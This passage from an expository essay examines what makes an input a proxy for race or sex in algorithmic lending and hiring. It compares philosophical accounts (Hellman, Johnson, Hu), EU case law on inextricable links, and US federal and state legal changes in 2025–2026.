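To know whether the law allows an input, a lender needs an account of which correlated inputs count as proxies. Measuring how well the input predicts race, and how much the lender's model relies on that information, is not enough. The philosopher Gabrielle Johnson calls the question of which inputs count the "hard proxy problem". A separate, practical problem is that an algorithm that loses one proxy will use another that correlates with race slightly less well. Hellman, who borrows Johnson's phrase, argues that nobody can solve the hard problem by studying correlations alone, and that the answer depends on what discrimination is and why the law protects some attributes and not others.

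In the US, a decision based on race must meet a high standard of justification. A decision based on a neutral trait needs justification only if the trait has a disparate impact, and the standard is lower. But if the trait counts as a proxy for race, the high standard applies.

### Statistics, history and intention

Hellman sorts the existing accounts into three families, according to the kind of connection that makes an input a proxy.

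Statistical accounts define a proxy by relationships in the data. An input may count as a proxy because it correlates with the protected attribute or, as Prince and Schwarcz propose, because it predicts the outcome through that attribute. Most of the tests that computer scientists have designed use statistical definitions.

On explanatory accounts, which Hellman also calls historical, whether an input is a proxy depends on why it is connected to the protected attribute. Hellman once proposed, and then criticised, a version in which an input is a proxy for race if the two correlate because of past discrimination or injustice. On Johnson's theory, an input is a proxy if it picks out the people it does because of a chain of causes that began with discrimination against the protected group. The theory does not require a correlation, and Johnson considers the usual focus on correlation a "red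 herring".

On Johnson's theory, a feature can apparently be a proxy for race without predicting it. Suppose banks once refused to lend in a district because its residents were Black, so the houses fell into disrepair. Today the district has the same racial mix as the rest of the city, so an auditor could not predict race from an address there better than chance (a balanced error of 0.5). If a lender now refuses applicants from the district because the houses are poor security, the theory would still seem to count the address as a proxy for race, since the chain of causes starts with the old refusals.

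On intentional accounts, an input is a proxy only if somebody chose it to select for or against a group. US constitutional law takes this approach, and Hellman finds its clearest statement in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts gave veterans a lifetime preference for state civil service jobs. The military excluded women from most positions at the time, and 97.7% of veterans were men. The Supreme Court held that the preference would count as sex discrimination only if the legislature had adopted it "because of" the harm to women, not merely in spite of it.

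Sharma's test at B = 19 would flag veteran status as a proxy for being a man, but that correlation did not affect the constitutional question.

### Three cases

Hellman compares the accounts by applying them to examples. In one, a life insurer is legally barred from using genetic information, but its algorithm uses membership in a Facebook support group for people with a particular genetic disease. In another, the unintentional redlining case described earlier, a bank's algorithm relies on ZIP codes. The table also includes the veterans' preference.

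| What makes an input a proxy | Support group | Unintentional redlining | Veterans' preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| It correlates with the attribute | Proxy | Proxy | Proxy |
| It predicts the outcome only through the attribute | Proxy | Not a proxy | Not a proxy |
| Past injustice explains the connection | Not a proxy | Proxy | Proxy |
| Someone chose it to select the group | Not a proxy | Not a proxy | Not a proxy |

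Hellman discusses the first two cases and reports the Court's ruling on the third. The other entries for veterans apply the same definitions to the facts of *Feeney*. Massachusetts wasn't using veteran status to predict anything, and if its aim was to reward military service, veteran status would serve that aim equally well among women alone. But the connection between veteran status and sex came largely from rules that kept women out of the military, so under the historical account, veteran status is a proxy for sex.

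The historical account fails to count membership in the support group as a proxy, because patients and their families would want to meet others in the same situation even in a society that had never mistreated people with genetic diseases. The intentional account excludes both algorithms, since nobody programmed either one to find a stand-in. On that account, there would be almost no proxies in machine learning.

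Only the simple correlation account counts all three as proxies, but it also counts nearly everything else. Under it, credit scores and the sickle cell gene variant that a doctor tests for would both be proxies for race.

### What the label is for

Hellman doesn't think we can choose between these accounts as descriptions of how the word "proxy" is used, because people use it in all of these ways. The word "discriminate" is similarly ambiguous. A law that sets the minimum driving age at sixteen discriminates by age in that it treats younger people differently, but few people think it discriminates in the sense that needs defending.

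Hellman argues that a normative concept of a proxy is more useful. Calling an input a proxy for race in this sense means claiming that we should treat a decision based on it as if it were based on race. The decision may still be justified, since even open use of race occasionally is. Someone who defends the result in *Feeney* can therefore agree that veteran status is a proxy for sex in the descriptive sense but deny that it is one in the normative sense.

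Johnson intends the theory to be descriptive, but tests it by asking whether examples feel "morally dubious". Hellman suspects that these feelings are already judgments about how we should treat the input, which would make the theory normative, but allows that Johnson may have a reply.

Proxy voting shows why the purpose matters. A club member who can't attend a meeting signs a form that names another member as proxy. That person is a proxy whether or not the two usually agree, so correlation is irrelevant. If the club's rules instead let the president pick the proxy, and the absent member has no control over the vote, the chosen person is still a proxy under the rules. But the arrangement defeats the purpose of voting if, as Hellman thinks, a vote should be an exercise of the voter's autonomy. Hellman concludes that we can't say what a proxy is for the purposes of discrimination until we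 know what discrimination is.

### What discrimination is, and why the law protects some attributes

Hellman borrows from the philosopher Lily Hu a distinction between two common views of what it means to treat someone worse *because* of their race. On the reasons view, the decision-maker must take race as a reason for the decision, while on the causes view, race only has to be one of the decision's causes.

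In Hellman's example, a manager named Jack is choosing between a white candidate, Jane, and a Black candidate, Jamal. Jack sincerely rejects race as a consideration but unconsciously sees Jamal as less qualified because of his race, and hires Jane. Jack has discriminated by race on the causes view but not on the reasons view.

If the reasons view is right, only the intentional account of proxies can be correct, and a machine learning model will almost never use a proxy unless a person instructs it to. Hellman suggests that one could avoid this conclusion by arguing that some of what an algorithm does is close enough to acting for a reason, but she doesn't pursue the argument. If the causes view is right, all three families of accounts remain possible, because a person's race can influence their ZIP code, which in turn influences a loan decision. Inputs with no causal connection to race don't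 count as proxies on this view.

To choose among the remaining accounts, we need to know why the law protects race and sex but not, say, the first letter of a surname. Hellman answers that treating people differently by race or sex is much more likely to express contempt for them. Combined with the causes view, this gives a test with two conditions. The protected attribute must help cause the decision through the input, and using the input must express much the same thing as using the attribute.

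Hellman applies the test to three inputs:

- A hiring system marks down graduates of Wellesley and Smith, two women's colleges. Wellesley is a proxy for sex, because people know it as a women's college and excluding its graduates expresses much the same as excluding women.
- ZIP code in the redlining case is plausibly a proxy for race, but this is a closer call. Lending by address has a racist history, and people's awareness of that history affects what the practice expresses today.
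- A university prefers applicants who would be the first in their family to graduate, in order to admit more Black and Latino students. First-generation status isn't a proxy for race, even though the university chose it for its connection with race, because preferring these applicants doesn't express what preferring a race would.

These verdicts depend little on how well an input predicts the group. In the earlier example of a women's alumni group, membership predicted sex with a balanced error of 0.49, barely better than guessing. A model that marked down members would still be using a proxy for sex, for the same reason as the hiring system.

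The opposite case is harder for Hellman. In the variation on the two-district example where the district and the house number reveal the group only when combined, a lender that approves exactly the addresses where members of A live refuses every member of B. Nobody who read the rule would recognise it as being about the group, so it seems to lack the expressive meaning that the test requires. Perhaps it would acquire that meaning once people learned what it did, but then the meaning would depend on the statistics. This gap matters because machine learning models can easily produce such rules.

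Hellman offers the expressive view as an illustration and doesn't defend it in the paper. Someone who thinks the law protects race to stop disadvantage from accumulating would probably care more about how many people a ZIP code excludes than about what the exclusion expresses.

The normative approach does make it less important to decide whether a feature is a proxy for a protected attribute or part of that attribute. If an employer refuses to hire anyone who uses a wheelchair, for example, wheelchair use could be a proxy for disability or part of what disability is. Hu raises the same question about race. Hu defends the view that some of the features a model finds to correlate with being Black are part of what being Black socially consists in, so a model that uses them may be using race itself. Hellman replies that the choice has no practical effect for wheelchair use, since an employer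 who uses a normative proxy must meet the same standard as one who uses the attribute. But the dispute would still matter if a feature were part of race on Hu's view and not a normative proxy on Hellman's.

### Inextricable links in European law

European courts have had to distinguish proxies from other correlated inputs without agreeing on a theory. The distinction matters because an employer or lender can defend indirect discrimination as a proportionate way to reach a legitimate aim, but can hardly ever defend direct discrimination. In the *Test-Achats* ruling of 2011, the EU's Court of Justice rejected insurance premiums based on sex, although sex helps predict claims.

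Direct discrimination in EU law doesn't require intent, so Weerts and colleagues argue that it can cover algorithms that nobody designed to discriminate. They focus on what they call inherent discrimination, where a decision rests on a criterion "inextricably linked" to a protected attribute. The standard example is pregnancy, which the European Court of Justice treated as inextricably linked to sex in *Dekker* (1990).

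Pregnancy would be a poor proxy for sex on most statistical measures. Suppose 4% of the women who apply to a firm are pregnant. The best guess of sex from pregnancy, "woman" for pregnant applicants and "man" for the rest, is wrong for 96% of women and no men, so the balanced error is 0.48. If the firm rejects pregnant applicants and hires everyone else, it selects 96% of women and 100% of men, which easily passes the American four-fifths rule. Under EU law, the firm has still directly discriminated against the women it rejected.

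Weerts and colleagues divide the legal question into two tests, one for proxy capacity and one for proxy use. The capacity test is whether the link is inextricable. British judges, whose reasoning the paper uses to interpret the EU cases, require "exact correspondence". Everyone whom the criterion disadvantages must belong to the protected group, though it needn't disadvantage every member:

P(protected group | disadvantaged by the criterion) = 1

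In *James v Eastleigh* (1990), people who had reached the state retirement age could use a swimming pool for free. Women reached that age at 60 and men at 65, so men aged 60 to 64 had to pay while women of the same age did not. The difference in retirement ages disadvantaged only men, and the fact that men aged 65 and over also swam for free did not affect the outcome of the case.

Sharma's test measures this kind of quantity, but with a threshold of 95% rather than 100%. The Northern lender wouldn't meet the 100% threshold, because it refuses 100 members of A as well as the 400 members of B who live in the South. A British court would therefore probably treat the rule as indirect discrimination and let the lender try to justify it.

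The Court of Justice has been less strict, and less consistent. These are the main cases that Weerts and colleagues discuss:

| Case | Criterion | Protected attribute | Direct discrimination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dekker* (1990) | Pregnancy | Sex | Yes |
| *James v Eastleigh* (1990, UK) | State retirement age | Sex | Yes |
| *Maruko* (2008) | Marriage, where same-sex couples can't marry | Sexual orientation | Yes |
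| *Jyske Finans* (2017) | Country of birth | Ethnic origin | No |
| *WABE* (2021) | Wearing any visible sign of belief at work | Religion | No |
| *WABE* (2021) | Wearing a large, conspicuous sign of belief | Religion | Liable to be |

The last entry isn't a case of exact correspondence, because a ban on large signs also affects people who want to display a political slogan. But the Court took account of religions that require a head covering.

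Weerts and colleagues connect the cases through a question judges often ask, whether the person would have been treated better *but for* the protected attribute. A man of 62 would have reached retirement age if he were a woman, and a same-sex couple in a country that denies them marriage would be married but for their orientation. They infer that direct discrimination requires a deterministic relationship between the criterion and the attribute, while a probabilistic one is enough for indirect discrimination. No court has stated this explicitly, so it is their interpretation of the cases and not settled law.

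The link must also be more than a pattern in the data. Under Sonna and Grastien's strictly logical definition, "husband" in the Adult income data is not a proxy for sex, because of a single exception, but Laos as a country of birth is a proxy for race. Weerts and colleagues expect a court to reach the opposite conclusion in both cases. "Husband" is a gendered word, and a man with that label would have a different one if he were a woman. But the Court held in *Jyske Finans* that a country of birth doesn't by itself establish a person's ethnic origin.

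It is unclear how far courts will go in accepting combinations of inputs as proxies. A requirement to have attended the former boys' school before it admitted girls is inherently discriminatory, and the reason is easy to explain. The lender that approves only A's addresses also meets the requirement of exact correspondence, since everyone it refuses belongs to B. But no one could explain why a member of B would have lived at a different house number if they had not belonged to B.

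A decision meets the use test if the criterion significantly influenced it. The criterion needn't be the only or main cause, but it must be more than part of the background. Suppose a women-only gym dismisses an employee for stealing from a bag in the changing room. She had access to the room only because she is a woman, but the gym dismissed her for theft. A British tribunal reasoned similarly about a woman whose manager dismissed her after their romantic relationship ended. It rejected the argument that she would have kept her job but for her sex, because the breakup was the reason for her dismissal.

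An algorithm can treat someone worse just by giving them a lower score, if the score has consequences. Once a claimant has shown both the link and the influence, the decision-maker generally cannot defend the criterion by explaining why it was useful. Weerts and colleagues warn that a model can pass both tests and still discriminate directly, because courts recognise other forms of direct discrimination. They also acknowledge a philosophical objection to "but for" reasoning, which is that sex and race shape so much of a person's life that it may make little sense to imagine changing one and keeping everything else the same.

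### Intent in American law

A constitutional challenge to a public body's neutral criterion requires intent, as the Supreme Court emphasised in *Feeney*. Hellman points out that the law is less clear on whether intent is sufficient. The question became urgent in 2023, when the Court stopped universities from considering race in admissions. Some might now adopt neutral preferences, such as one for first-generation students, partly because they expect to admit more minority students that way. Sonja Starr and Hellman have argued that the Constitution allows this, and Brian Fitzpatrick that it doesn't.

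In July 2025, the Justice Department issued a memorandum for organisations that receive federal funds. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, the memorandum declares neutral criteria that "function as proxies for protected characteristics" unlawful if someone designed or applied them to advantage or disadvantage people on the basis of those characteristics. Its examples include "lived experience" and the targeting of particular areas. Littler's *Department of Justice Offers Further Guidance Regarding Unlawful Discrimination* describes another example, in which a university asks candidates for teaching posts how their cultural background informs their teaching and uses the answers to judge them by race or ethnicity. Harvard EELP's *DOJ Issued New Guidance on Unlawful Discrimination* (2025) lists socioeconomic and first-generation status among the criteria the memorandum discourages.

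The memorandum is non-binding (Debevoise, *Key Takeaways*, 2025), but organisations have a reason to take it seriously. The department issued it soon after beginning an initiative to pursue recipients of federal funds under the False Claims Act (Cooley, *US DOJ Memo Clarifies DEI Compliance for Federal Funding Recipients*, 2025).

Under this standard, two universities could adopt the same first-generation preference, admit the same students and get different verdicts, because one wanted more racial diversity and the other wanted to help poorer families. No test of the data could distinguish the two cases. Hellman would allow both. The standard also treats an intention to help a group the same as an intention to harm one, whereas earlier concerns about proxies focused almost entirely on exclusion.

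Credit law has moved in the same direction. On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the "effects test" from the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* summarises the change and states that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* reports that the test had been in the regulation since 1977 and connects its removal to an April 2025 executive order directing agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their rules and enforcement.

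The credit rule still covers proxies, but only where there is intent. The legal blog Financial Services Perspectives (2026) advises lenders that regulators will still treat neutral criteria "adopted as proxies for protected characteristics" as intentional disparate treatment. A prejudiced bank that chooses a district because of who lives there is therefore still liable, but a bank whose model merely learned that the district predicts default probably isn't.

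If that bank runs a predictability test, finds that the district predicts race, and keeps using the district because it also predicts default, then by the reasoning in *Feeney* the bank is acting in spite of the effect, not because of it. The test result would show what the bank knew, which might help to prove intent alongside other evidence, but that knowledge wouldn't establish purpose by itself.

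The rule also stops lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special purpose credit programs. A lender that instead defined eligibility by neighbourhood, hoping to reach the same people, would face much the same question as the university with the first-generation preference.

The rule is in force, but opponents are challenging it in court. Two non-profits and two fair lending consultancies sued on 27 May, according to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026). Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the written arguments in one challenge won't be complete until 12 January 2027. The central dispute is whether the Act allows disparate-impact claims. The Supreme Court has accepted such claims in employment and housing but has never directly decided the question for credit.

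Federal agencies held a very different position two years earlier. The Department of Justice's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights* (2024) warned that automated systems "can correlate data with protected classes, which can lead to discriminatory outcomes". It didn't limit this concern to deliberate proxies, and it referred to guidance from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) on how algorithms can cause a disparate impact. By June 2026, the department was accusing the EEOC of breaking civil rights law through guidelines that effectively pressured employers to consider race, according to CBS News' *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws*.

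### Where effects still count

The credit rule doesn't change the Fair Housing Act or state law, as Financial Services Perspectives notes, so a mortgage lender can still face a disparate-impact claim over an input it chose without intending to discriminate.

The attorneys general of fourteen states, including California, Illinois, Massachusetts and New York, published their own position in September 2026 in the *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They maintain that civil rights law covers practices with "the intent or effect of discrimination". A neutral practice has an unlawful effect if it harms a group unnecessarily and unfairly even though a less harmful option is available. They add that the president and federal agencies can't rewrite laws that Congress passed. Like the Justice Department's memorandum, the guidance creates no new obligations, and it is best read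 as a statement of how these states interpret the law they already enforce.

The attorneys general argue that looking at effects can "smoke out well-disguised intentional discrimination", and the Office of Legal Counsel also accepts disparate impact as a sign of likely intent. The two disagree about harmful, unjustified practices that have no bad intent behind them, which is usually the case when a model finds a proxy by itself.

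Britain's equality regulator, the Equality and Human Rights Commission, has also been looking at the effects of tools that let employers choose who sees a job advertisement. The ODI's *Data Ethics Professionals #16*, a notice for a talk by the commission's AI compliance lead, describes the commission's work on these tools with LinkedIn. Employers can select an audience by current employer, education or group membership, and these can act as proxies without anyone meaning to discriminate. The algorithms may then steer women towards care and administrative jobs and men towards better-paid technical ones. The commission treats this as a risk of indirect discrimination, which an employer could still try to justify. It has made recommendations to platforms that offer such tools.

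Insurance regulators have come closest to writing a statistical account of proxies into a rule. Colorado's 2023 draft regulation for life insurers used the coefficient-shift test, and New York's regulator has required insurers to give a plausible causal explanation for certain inputs.

None of the general standards in the table below makes correlation with a protected attribute unlawful by itself. The odd-number lender, whose file reveals the group but whose decisions are unrelated to it, would violate none of them. The third column shows how each standard applies to a lender whose blind model has learned, without anyone intending it, to approve only applicants from the North.

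| Standard | What makes a neutral input unlawful | The blind Northern model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Constitution, for public bodies | Intent | Not discrimination | Supreme Court case law, including *Feeney* |
| July 2025 memorandum, for recipients of federal funds | Intent to help or harm a group | Not an unlawful proxy | Non-binding guidance |
| April 2026 federal credit rule | Intent | Not covered | In force, under challenge |
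| Fair Housing Act, for mortgages | Intent or unjustified effect | Unlawful if the lender can't justify it | Supreme Court accepted effect claims in 2015 |
| State law, as the 14 attorneys general read it | Intent or unjustified effect | Unlawful if the lender can't justify it | Guidance on existing law |
| Direct discrimination in EU law | Inextricable link and significant influence | Probably not direct, because the link is only probabilistic | Case law without a clear boundary |
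| Indirect discrimination in EU and UK law | Unjustified effect | Unlawful if the lender can't justify it | Established law |
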